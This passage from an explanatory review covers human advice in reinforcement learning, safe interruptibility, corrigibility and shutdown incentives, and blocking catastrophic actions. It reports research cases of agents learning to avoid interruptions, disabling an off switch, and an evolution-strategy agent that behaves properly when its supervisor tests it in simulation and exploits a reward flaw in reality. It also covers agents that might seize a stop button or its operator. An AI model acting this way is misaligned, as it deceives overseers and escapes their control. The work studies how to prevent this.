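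They also repeated the two larger experiments, and the original method again beat unadvised SARSA, over 50 runs in the 20 by 20 grid and 30 runs in cart-pole. In their version of cart-pole, an episode ended in success after 200 steps instead of 10,000, but it also ended if the cart left the track. These results agree with the 2015 paper. The flaw went unnoticed there because Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested advice that was broadly right, and the method fails when the advice is wrong.

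### Advice that expires

The replacement that Behboudian and colleagues propose, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only. Alongside them, it learns Φ from the advice with the same update as before, and it chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/N after each episode, reaching 0 after N episodes. From then on, the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner whose Q-values contain none of the adviser's reward. It still needs to explore after that point, because if exploration has also dropped to zero, it may never try the actions that bad advice steered it away from.

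The minus sign in the formula is correct because Φ learns from the negative of the adviser's reward. A praised action therefore has a negative Φ, and subtracting it raises the action's score. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) uses a plus sign because its Φ learns from the adviser's reward directly. Combining the update from one paper with the formula from the other would make the agent do the opposite of what its adviser recommends. Testing the agent without advice wouldn't reveal this mistake, because Φ is then zero under either convention.

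In the earlier example, where the true values are 0.9 and 0.6 and bad advice has given the worse action a Φ of −1, PIES at first scores the worse action at 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The better action scores higher once ξ falls below 0.3, which happens in the 37th episode if N is 50 and in the fifth if N is 5.

PIES found the best policy in the four-cell grid even with the bad adviser, and good advice sped up learning a little. The gains were clearer in the 20 by 20 grid and in cart-pole, where PIES beat both unadvised SARSA and the corrected version of the older method. But Behboudian and colleagues chose N to suit the advice, using 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one in the four-cell grid. Satsangi and Behboudian point out that in a real application the designer usually can't know in advance how good the advice will be.

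At the start of each episode, the agent therefore chooses whether to follow its own Q-values or the adviser's Φ, and it compares the results. The simplest variant, Lazy PIES, picks between them with equal probability until the adviser's average return falls below that of the agent's own policy, then drops the adviser permanently. Two other variants also estimate how much the agent's own policy is likely to improve, which matters when the advice is decent but not the best. In one grid, an adviser led the agent to a nearby exit with a reward of 5, when the goal had a reward of 100. A simple rule that favoured whichever option had produced higher returns so far kept following the adviser, because the agent's own policy was still poor. The two variants that estimated future improvement recovered the best policy.

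Comparing the two options this way has a drawback that the original PIES doesn't have. If the person never gives advice, Φ is zero for every action, so Lazy PIES moves arbitrarily throughout any episode in which it follows the adviser. This would happen in about half its episodes until it drops the adviser. Satsangi and Behboudian don't test this case, but a program could avoid the problem by making the adviser available only after the first advice arrives.

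The original PIES has a different problem with late advice. The weight it gives to advice falls with every episode, even if nobody has given any yet. With N at 50, a person who watches for 50 episodes and then offers a useful correction has no effect. Starting the decay at the first piece of advice would fix this too.

A designer might instead fade out the shaping reward itself, but this is easy to get wrong. If a weight wₖ multiplies the whole shaping reward, as in wₖ[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)], the terms no longer cancel. In the three-state example, if the weight drops from 1 to 0 after the first move, the agent receives 1.6 for going from A to B and never receives the later −4. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s), which here equals 0 − 2 = −2, the same total as before.

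### Two separate tests

Silent-human equivalence does not guarantee a stable optimal policy, or vice versa. In dynamic potential-based advice, R† is zero everywhere if the person gives no advice. If every potential also starts at zero, each update is β[0 + γ × 0 − 0] = 0, so the potentials stay at zero and the agent receives no extra reward. Coded carefully, the method reproduces the unassisted run exactly without advice, but bad advice can leave the agent with a permanently worse policy. Potential-based shaping with a built-in potential keeps the optimal policy but changes the run even when nobody intervenes.

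Each property therefore needs its own experiment, and testing with good advice won't reveal a failure of either. The same-seed test covers the first property. Testing the second requires a deliberately wrong adviser, like the one in the four-cell grid, and a run long enough for the policy to settle.

Even the first property depends on how the weights are initialised. In the cart-pole experiments, Behboudian and colleagues gave the weights behind both Q and Φ random starting values between 0 and 0.001. Each value is the sum of eight such weights, so Φ could start between 0 and 0.008. With a silent adviser, dynamic potential-based advice would then give nonzero rewards from the first step. These would be less than 1% of the task reward of 1 per step, so the effect on final performance is probably negligible. Under PIES, however, the agent subtracts Φ directly from Q-values that start in the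 same range, so Φ could change the agent's first moves even if the adviser has said nothing. Starting the weights behind Φ at exactly zero removes the problem.

Tuning can also break the equivalence. In cart-pole, Behboudian and colleagues compared plain SARSA and PIES fairly by searching the same range of learning rates for both, and the best rate was 0.1 for SARSA and 0.2 for PIES. But a person who installs PIES with its tuned settings and then gives no advice is running SARSA at 0.2, which did worse than 0.1 for an unadvised agent.

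### Labels on actions instead of rewards

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, avoids changing the reward by treating feedback as a judgement about whether an action is right. Their algorithm is Advise, the label-counting method mentioned earlier. If Δ is an action's count of "right" labels minus "wrong" ones, and each label is correct with probability C, the probability that the action is right, judging by the labels alone, is

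P(s, a) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ].

If C is 0.8 and an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, P is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With no labels, Δ is 0 and P is 1/2 for every action, whatever the value of C.

For each action, the agent multiplies P by the probability it would give that action from its own experience, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose its own probabilities for four actions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the person is silent, P is 1/2 for every action, so rescaling restores the original probabilities. If the second action has two "right" labels, its probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.45. Like Advise, many methods of this kind treat an unlabelled action as unjudged, although some teachers mean something by their silence.

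The baseline for this comparison must use the same learner as Advise. Griffith and colleagues combined the labels with Bayesian Q-learning, which tracks the uncertainty in each Q-value and uses it to estimate the probability that each action is best. Even without labels, an Advise agent would behave differently from an epsilon-greedy Q-learner because the learners differ.

Unlike PIES, Advise has no decay to limit the damage from bad labels. If the person wrongly gives the best action three more "wrong" labels than "right" ones, P for that action is 0.008/(0.008 + 0.512), or about 0.015, against 0.5 for an unlabelled action. The agent's own evidence would then have to favour the best action by more than 32 to 1. A Bayesian learner can become that confident, but only if it still tries the action often enough, and the labels make that less likely. The program also gives each mistake far too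 much weight if it takes C to be 0.99 when the person is right only 80% of the time. Bahrpeyma lists policy shaping among the methods with empirical support but no proof that the agent recovers the optimal policy.

### Trust that runs out

Probabilistic policy reuse, which Fernández and Veloso proposed in 2006, also leaves the reward unchanged. They designed it to reuse policies from earlier tasks, but it can also reuse a person's stored advice. When advice exists for the current state, the agent follows it with probability ψ and otherwise uses its normal rule, such as epsilon-greedy choice. The program multiplies ψ by a number slightly below 1 after each step, so the agent relies on the advice less and less.

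If ψ starts at 0.8 and falls by 5% per step, it is about 0.39 after 14 steps and 0.08 after 45. If advice is always available, the agent is expected to follow it on 0.8/0.05 = 16 steps in total. In Fernández and Veloso's version, ψ returns to its starting value at the beginning of each episode, so the advice would steer the first steps of every episode indefinitely. A designer who wants the agent to stop relying on advice has to let ψ decay across episodes as well.

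The method differs from unassisted Q-learning only in how the agent chooses actions. The update rule, reward and starting values are the same. If nobody gives advice, the agent always uses its normal rule, and its run matches the baseline's as long as the program doesn't draw a random number to decide whether to follow advice when there is none. Bad advice wastes some steps, but Q-learning can still find the optimal policy once ψ has faded, provided the agent keeps exploring. Fernández and Veloso found that reusing an old policy improved learning over several strategies that didn't reuse one. The benefit depends on how well the old policy fits the new task. Bignold and colleagues later applied the method to retained human advice and reported substantially better performance than an unassisted Q-learner.

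### Where the theory stands

Bahrpeyma's review, from August 2026, sorts methods into five classes by the strongest guarantee that has held up under scrutiny. Fixed potential-based shaping is in the top class because it preserves the optimal policy exactly. PIES is in the second because it recovers the optimal policy only once the advice has faded. The original paper on dynamic potential-based advice also claimed exact preservation, but the review places that method in the lowest class.

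The review also shows how little of this theory applies to live human feedback. None of its 21 entries for methods that revise an added reward during training takes its signal from a person interacting with the agent. Methods that do, such as TAMER and Advise, either replace the task reward or directly influence the agent's choice of action. Bahrpeyma assembled the collection by following citations and doesn't present it as exhaustive, so the gap may be partly due to which papers were included. Even so, the advisers in the experiments with dynamic potential-based advice and PIES were all fixed rules or trained networks. Those experiments don't test how well the methods work with people, who are inconsistent, get tired and change their standards as the agent improves.

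Many modern agents store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. If a program updates the arrival potential of a stored move but not the departure potential, the terms stop cancelling. Updating both avoids this, but the agent's learning problem then changes slightly whenever the potential does. Neural networks also add effects that the proofs don't cover. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 study by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked, although in theory it should make no difference.

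On present evidence, the safest design for a live channel lets the person's input influence only the choice of action, not the reward, and eventually ends that influence. The table is for the case where any learned potential starts at exactly zero and the program draws no extra random numbers.

| Method | If the person never helps | If the advice is bad | If the advice is good |
|---|---|---|---|
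| Advice added directly to the reward | Same run as the baseline | Can change the final policy | Unreliable: the agent chased reward cycles in the 20 by 20 grid |
| Fixed potential-based shaping | Different run, unless the potential is zero everywhere | Optimal policy stays the same, but learning may be slower | Faster, if the potential is well chosen |
| Dynamic potential-based advice | Same run | Can settle on a worse policy | Faster in the 20 by 20 grid and cart-pole |
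| Corrected version of that method | Same run | Optimal policy stays the same | Slower than no advice in the four-cell grid |
| PIES | Same run | Recovers after the advice fades, with enough exploration | Faster, with a decay rate that suits the advice |
| Lazy PIES | Wastes about half of the early episodes | Drops the adviser once its own results are better | Faster in the 20 by 20 grid and cart-pole |
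| Policy shaping (Advise) | Same run as its own Bayesian learner | Bad labels persist, with no proof of recovery | Raises the probability of the labelled actions at once |
| Probabilistic policy reuse | Same run | Recovers if trust fades for good and exploration continues | Faster, if the advice fits the task |

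## Does being overridden distort what the agent learns?

Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying is more important, so it earns a reward of 1, against 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent going out, an attempt to carry a box is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside and sort, even though the staff only meant to keep it dry.

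Silent-human equivalence doesn't cover this problem, because the distortion comes from people intervening. If it never rained, the staff wouldn't intervene, and the robot would learn exactly as it would without them.

### Making the interruption look like the agent's own choice

When staff carry the robot indoors, the robot experiences this as something that happens outside, like bad terrain. Orseau and Armstrong instead let the interruption temporarily replace the robot's policy, so that the robot drives itself indoors and records the move as its own action. The resulting policy is

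INT_θ(π)(a | s) = θ·I(s)·π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a | s).

This is the earlier mixture formula with g = θ·I(s). π_INT is the interruption policy (such as "drive inside"), and I(s), which is between 0 and 1, sets how strongly state s calls for an interruption. The agent follows only its own policy π if θ is 0, or if I(s) is 0 everywhere because nobody presses the button.

θ is the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button, not the probability that someone presses it. At θ = 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten. The theory depends on these lapses because an agent that always obeys may never learn what its other actions would do in a state where people always interrupt it.

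A safely interruptible agent, as defined earlier, learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again. To check this at time t, take the history hₜ that the interrupted agent has actually lived through. Then compare two futures without interruptions, one under the optimal policy π* and one under the agent's own policy π. In symbols, the requirement is that

V(π* | hₜ) − V(π | hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1,

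where V is the expected discounted reward from that point on. This must hold for every choice of I and π_INT, with some sequence of values θₜ that rises to 1. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time shrinks to zero.

### A case where avoiding interruptions pays

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state s₁, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and leads to s₂. In s₂, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns nothing.

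Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions in s₂, the same policy is worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 1.75, even if nobody interrupts it after that. Always taking b in s₁ is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. The policy best adapted to interruptions therefore stays in s₁, where nobody interrupts it. If the interruptions then stop for good, this policy remains worth 0.2 less than always taking a.

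In this example, a safely interruptible agent keeps going to s₂ and earns less than 1.75 for as long as people keep interrupting it, although it could earn 1.8 by staying away. The designer accepts the lower reward so that the agent doesn't learn to avoid its supervisor.

### Why Q-learning passes and SARSA fails

Suppose θ is 0.5 and the agent has just taken a in s₁ and arrived in s₂. Q-learning updates its estimate for that move towards

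1 + 0.5 × max[Q(s₂, a), Q(s₂, b)].

The true optimal values in s₂ are 2 for a and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for b. The maximum is 2, so the target is 2 whether or not an interruption follows. When an interruption forces b, the agent still updates its estimate for b, and it correctly learns that b earns no immediate reward in s₂. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each estimate, not the value that the estimate approaches. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, all its estimates converge to the optimal values, and its own policy becomes optimal as it explores less.

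SARSA uses the value of the next executed action instead of the maximum, and in s₂ that action is b at least half the time. Even with the correct optimal values in s₂, the agent's average target for a in s₁ would be at most 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75. Action b in s₁ is worth at least 1.8, because the agent can repeat it, so SARSA learns to stay in s₁. As θ approaches 1, the value of a in s₁ falls to 1.5 or less.

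Orseau and Armstrong repair it by changing one term. Safe SARSA uses the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy in s′, even if an interruption then forces a different one. In s₂ the agent's own policy would choose a, apart from some exploration, so the target for a in s₁ returns to 2 as exploration fades.

If the program draws a′ once, learns from it and then proposes it as the next action, Safe SARSA is identical to SARSA whenever nobody interrupts. If the program makes a separate draw for the learning step, it uses extra random numbers, and the agent may learn from a different action than the one it takes next. This mismatch breaks silent-human equivalence because it changes the distribution of runs even when nobody interrupts.

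All these results also require the learner to record the action that the robot executed. Suppose the program overrides a with b in s₂ but the agent records a. The recorded reward for a is then zero half the time. The agent's estimate for a in s₂ falls to at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, its estimate for a in s₁ falls to at most 1.75, and Q-learning now ranks b higher as well. This happens by default in a black-box protocol program like that of Abel and colleagues, because the agent receives only states and rewards. To make a Q-learner safely interruptible, a designer therefore has to tell it which action was executed. The question of which action to record also arises when a robot learns from human takeovers.

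### What the proof requires

The theorems for Q-learning and Safe SARSA require finitely many states, bounded rewards and the usual shrinking learning rates. The environment must also be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes robots that can destroy themselves, even though they are obvious candidates for a stop button. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions, and θ must approach 1 only in the limit.

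One schedule that meets these conditions sets the exploration rate to c/√n and θ to 1 − c′/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If c′ is 1, the agent obeys 90% of presses by its hundredth visit to a state and 99% by its ten-thousandth. Another schedule that also meets the conditions sets θ to 1 − 1/log t, where t is the total number of steps. The agent then obeys 90% of presses after about 22,000 steps and 99% after about 10⁴³.

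Choosing a smaller c′ makes the agent more obedient from the start but also makes it explore less. With c′ at 0.01, the agent obeys 99% of presses on its first visit to a state. In a state with four actions where someone always presses the button, the agent takes an action that neither it nor the interruption policy favours with probability c·c′/(4n) on visit n. Over a million visits, it would try that action about 3.6 times on average if both constants are 1, and about 0.04 times if c′ is 0.01. The expected number of tries grows without limit, which is enough for the proof but not for a real robot. In practice people interrupt far less often, so faster schedules may be good enough.

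Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker, average version of the property for an ideal planning agent in every deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, though no computer could run the agent itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on AI systems and human override, describes the guarantee as algorithm-specific and asymptotic. The guarantee does not limit how far the agent's policy may be from the optimal one after a given number of steps.

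The guarantee may also be unsuitable for interruptions the agent should expect. If staff switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish delivering what it is carrying before then. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled interruptions to future work and suggest they may need a completely different solution.

### Why not delete the interrupted episodes?

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that a simpler approach, deleting every interrupted episode from the training data, can lead to more interruptions. In its example, an agent chooses between action a, with an average reward of 1/3, and action b, with an average reward of 1/2. Action a sometimes leads to a bad state where someone always interrupts the agent. Deleting those episodes leaves only the good outcomes of a, which raises its estimated average to 2/3. The agent then prefers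 a, so it reaches the bad state more often and people have to interrupt it more.

The deletion causes bias because it depends on how the action turned out. Deleting single steps can be safe if the decision to interrupt depends only on the state before the action, since the remaining steps still give a fair sample of each action's results.

### What other algorithms do

Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning the values of actions, could easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, attributes the difference in interruptibility between algorithms to whether they learn off-policy or on-policy. On this account, on-policy methods such as SARSA and policy gradient are not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes them.

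Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that this division doesn't predict how algorithms behave. They add a function P_A(a | π, s) to the Markov decision process, which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. In the ordinary model, that probability is π(a | s). The resulting modified-action Markov decision process can represent a supervisor's veto, a broken motor or a safety filter. Because P_A depends on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the policy and then decides whether to let the agent continue.

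An algorithm's response depends on what it tries to achieve in the limit:

- Q-learning learns the best policy for the environment without modifications. So does Virtual SARSA, which learns from the agent's own intended next action, as Safe SARSA does. Virtual SARSA is on-policy, which is why the older explanation fails.
- Empirical SARSA learns from the executed next action. It takes future overrides into account but not an override of the action it is choosing now. In some environments it has no stable solution.
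- Black-box policy search, which includes evolution strategies and genetic algorithms, tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most. It adapts to overrides in any way that increases reward.

This answers the question about policy search for the black-box methods. Left as they are, they can learn to avoid supervision.

Langlois and Everitt demonstrated the differences in a task whose reward has an exploitable flaw. The agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, but a random 10% of the time it gets the other one. Completing the job properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor tests its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the job and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

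Each algorithm was trained 100 times for ten million steps and reached the same policy in every run. Q-learning and Virtual SARSA chose reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere and were caught. Empirical SARSA stayed in the simulation and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, so it passed the supervisor's test.

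They also ran the four algorithms in versions of two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In one, a supervisor may permanently stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first detours to disable its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. The rewards in the table follow from the rules of the simulation task, assuming each agent uses its final policy and no longer explores, and they compare with 1.8 for honest work in reality.

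| Algorithm | Reward in the simulation task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual SARSA | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | 2.7 | Yes | No |

The agent that deceives its supervisor earns the highest reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that the Q-learning and Virtual SARSA agents are preferable despite their low scores, because their visible failures reveal the flaw in the reward. An agent that adapts to overrides may also learn to fool an automated blocker trained to imitate a person.

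The last two columns show the drawback that an algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to its own controls, because both make the executed action differ from the intended one. The designer can make the agent treat the two cases differently by choosing which action it records. If the agent records its intended action when it is drunk, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. When a supervisor overrides the agent, it should record the executed action.

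Policy-gradient methods remain less well understood. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early method of this kind, with a program that mostly executed the policy's least probable actions. REINFORCE earned an average of −0.54, slightly below the −0.46 of the algorithms that ignored the modification, while the evolution strategy earned 0.55. They left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

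A small experiment in Richard Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* seemed to contradict the theory, but it didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Möhn reported that interruptions noticeably changed how both algorithms balanced a pole on a cart, but he had ended the episode at each interruption instead of switching the agent to another policy. He later marked his conclusions as outdated. Rerunning the experiment with ten times as much data left him with "more questions than answers".

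### When several agents learn together

Interrupting one agent can also affect what an uninterrupted agent learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui et al., 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty to avoid the delays. Adam can still take over, but he is now afraid to brake even when the road is snowy.

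The original definition of safe interruptibility is hard to apply here because the best policy for one car depends on what the other car does. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with dynamic safe interruptibility, which has two conditions. The agents must keep exploring everything, and interruptions must not affect how an agent updates its estimates, given the current estimates, state and action. This protects each learning step but not necessarily the final result. If the agents could settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, interruptions may still push them towards one rather than another.

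Q-learning meets the conditions if every agent sees what all the others did and learns values for their combined actions. Each agent can then account for any change in reward. But the number of combinations grows quickly as agents are added, and five agents with four actions each have 1,024 combined actions.

Interruptions can distort what agents learn, even in a simple game, if each agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents earn 1 if they choose the same number, 0 or 1, and nothing otherwise. Interruptions force the first agent to choose 0 and the second to choose 1. If the second agent prefers 1 and explores 20% of the time, it chooses 0 with probability 0.1 when nobody interrupts it. If it obeys interruptions half the time, that probability falls to 0.05. This also halves the first agent's average reward for choosing 0, and the first agent can't tell that interruptions caused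 the drop.

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent when any of them is interrupted, and dropping those steps from the training data. This avoids the bias that comes from deleting whole episodes because, in their model, the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on the outcome of the step. Their proofs cover agents that store values in a table, and they warn that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into.

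### Agents that plan around the button

A planning agent can ignore interruptions if its model of the world leaves them out, as in Orseau and Armstrong's ideal agent. The problem is harder if the model includes the button and the person who might press it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. A capable AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

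His proposal is to pay the agent for being stopped. Suppose a robot expects to earn 10 if it continues and 0 if someone stops it, and the chance of a stop is p. Its expected reward is 10(1 − p). If p is 0.5, disabling the button raises this from 5 to 10, so the robot would accept any cost below 5 to do it. Now add a compensatory reward of 10 whenever someone presses the button. The expected reward becomes

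10(1 − p) + (0 + 10)p = 10,

whatever the value of p, and the robot has no reason to change the chance of a press in either direction. This is called utility indifference. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapts the idea to agents that are still learning what to value and might otherwise manipulate that process.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies corrigible agents, which cooperate when their creators try to correct them. Such an agent should shut down when someone presses its shutdown button, and should neither prevent nor cause a press. It should also ensure that any new agents it creates behave the same way. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. In work on planning agents, this last requirement is the closest counterpart to silent-human equivalence, and later definitions keep it. For example, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete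 Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires the agent to pursue its objectives effectively when nobody is shutting it down.

Compensation can violate that demand even if nobody presses the button. Suppose a shelf in the warehouse is unstable on 10% of days. Checking it lowers the robot's reward by 0.5 and prevents an accident that would lower it by 20. Without a button, the robot checks, because skipping the check would lose it 2 on average. Now suppose the robot has a button and staff always stop it when the shelf is unstable. If the designer sets the compensation equal to the robot's reward on a day without a stop, the robot receives the same amount whether or not the shelf is stable. A check would then only reduce its reward, so it no longer checks. On the 90% of days when nobody presses the button, it therefore behaves differently from a robot without one. A Q-learner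 doesn't have this problem because it has no model of the person from which to predict a stop.

The compensation must also be exact. If it were 11 in the earlier example, the robot would gain by getting someone to press the button, and if it were 9, the robot would gain by preventing a press. Even with exact compensation, a robot that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed has no reason to use resources to repair it or to build a button into another robot. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had been shown to meet all their requirements.

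Later work has found the conflict to be more general. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, summarises three theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. They show that agents whose decision-making meets seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent the button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Qualities that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen this incentive.

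Other results are more hopeful. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that an agent accepts shutdown, neither prevents nor causes it, and otherwise pursues the goal as usual. An extension covers agents that the agent creates. In the older off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It has a reason to accept being stopped because the person's decision to press the off switch is useful evidence of what they want. This works only if the agent is already trying to serve the person, and how to build such an agent is an unsolved problem.

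Researchers also disagree about whether indifference is the right aim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown. If an agent's actions would lead to a catastrophe, it may be better for the agent to encourage people to stop it.

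## Can a person block disasters and then stop watching?

In the lava grid, only a few moves are catastrophic, such as the step right from cell 33. Abel and colleagues designed a blocking program, which they call action pruning, that needs a person to block each of these moves only once. When the agent first proposes to move right from cell 33:

1. The person vetoes the move, and the program withholds it from the environment.
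2. The program tells the agent that it is still in cell 33 and gives it a reward of −200 or less.
3. The program stores the pair (cell 33, right) and blocks it automatically from then on.
4. The agent chooses again.

Once the agent has tried every catastrophic move, the stored list is complete and the person can stop watching. It is hard to know when that has happened, because an agent that rarely explores might not try the last catastrophic move until long after the person has left.

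With a discount factor of 0.9, the blocked move in cell 33 is worth −200 + 0.9 × 0.9 = −199.19 to a Q-learner, while the best move is worth 0.9. If the program returned the agent to its cell with no penalty, the blocked move would be worth 0.81. The agent would still learn to prefer the best move, but it would waste more steps doing so. A large penalty creates a problem for an on-policy learner such as SARSA. If it explores 20% of the time, it tries the blocked move on 5% of its visits to cell 33, which lowers the cell's value by about 10. It therefore learns to avoid the cell, even though the program keeps it safe there.

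Neural networks can also generalise the penalty too widely. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) shows that when an agent learns to avoid an invalid action in one state, it can become less likely to take the same action in unvisited states where it is valid. An agent penalised for moving right when it is next to the lava might become less likely to move right elsewhere. A designer could instead remove blocked moves from the agent's options before it chooses, but a program that treats the agent as a black box can't do this.

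### How much must the person know?

The person may know only roughly how good each action is. Suppose each of their estimates, Q_H(s, a), is within β of the true optimal value, Q*(s, a). Under Abel and colleagues' rule, the person blocks an action if its estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state.

This rule never blocks the best action. Its estimate can be at most β too low, and a rival's estimate at most β too high, so the best action can trail by no more than 2β. For any action a that the rule allows, and the best action a*,

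Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_H(s, a) − β ≥ max Q_H − 3β ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 4β.

No allowed action is therefore more than 4β worse than the best one. Here is a case with β = 1, where the highest estimate is 9 and the rule blocks anything below 7:

| Action | True value | Person's estimate | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 6 | No |

Action B is exactly 4β worse than A and only just survives.

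Abel and colleagues also state that the agent's whole policy is never worth more than 4β less than the optimal policy. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it covers single actions and an agent can lose up to 4β at every step. Take a task with one state, where one action earns 1, another earns 0, and both leave the agent where it is. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the better action is worth 10. Taking the worse action once and the better one ever after is worth 9. If β is 0.25, the person might estimate these values as 9.75 and 9.25, and the rule would allow both actions. An agent that always takes the worse one earns nothing, so it loses 10, when the stated bound allows a loss of only 1. The correct bound adds up the discounted losses:

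4β + γ4β + γ²4β + … = 4β/(1 − γ),

which is 10 in this example. A competent learner would soon find the better action, but Abel and colleagues state their bound for all times, including the start of training.

### Two tests without a person

Abel and colleagues tested blocking in two simple tasks, using a program to do the blocking in both. The first was Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong, to which they added a large penalty for moving the paddle above a speed limit. The program read the paddle's speed and stopped any move that would exceed the limit. Over 16 trials, the unblocked agent gradually learned to slow down, and after 400,000 actions it performed almost as well as the blocked one. The unblocked agent's total return over the whole period was about five times worse, which is unsurprising because the blocked agent could never exceed the limit. The more useful finding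 is that the blocks didn't visibly harm the agent's learning, although it experienced them as strange jumps back to the same state.

In the second task, a simulated taxi had to pick up one passenger in a 10-by-10 grid and deliver them. The program blocked any attempt to drop the passenger off in the wrong place and gave a penalty of just 0.01, since the aim was to save time, not to prevent disasters. Blocking improved the total reward of a Q-learner, but it helped R-MAX much more. R-MAX builds a model of its environment and systematically tries unfamiliar actions, and with blocking it solved the task after a few episodes. Both blocking rules were simple and known in advance, so the experiments don't show whether a person would spot a bad action in time.

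### Training a classifier to take over

A list of blocked moves doesn't help in a game with millions of possible screens, because the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same one twice. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) instead trained a classifier to imitate the person's blocking decisions. They tested it on three Atari games, with two of the researchers acting as overseers.

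A new agent first played for about four hours at reduced speed while a person watched every frame. If the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, on the record of which actions the person had blocked. The Blocker replaced the person, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

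| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What happened to a blocked action | Catastrophes with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone near the bottom of the screen | The paddle moved up instead | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action, without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on the first level | The agent had to choose again | One death per 10,000 frames |

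Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, and in Road Runner they died about once every 200 frames. The overseen agents also learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on several other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

These conditions were favourable because the researchers chose catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment, which meant the overseer needed no skill at the game. Many real accidents cannot be avoided so late. Abel and colleagues point out that the supervisor of a fast car has to recognise danger much earlier than the supervisor of a slow one, which can brake just before an obstacle.

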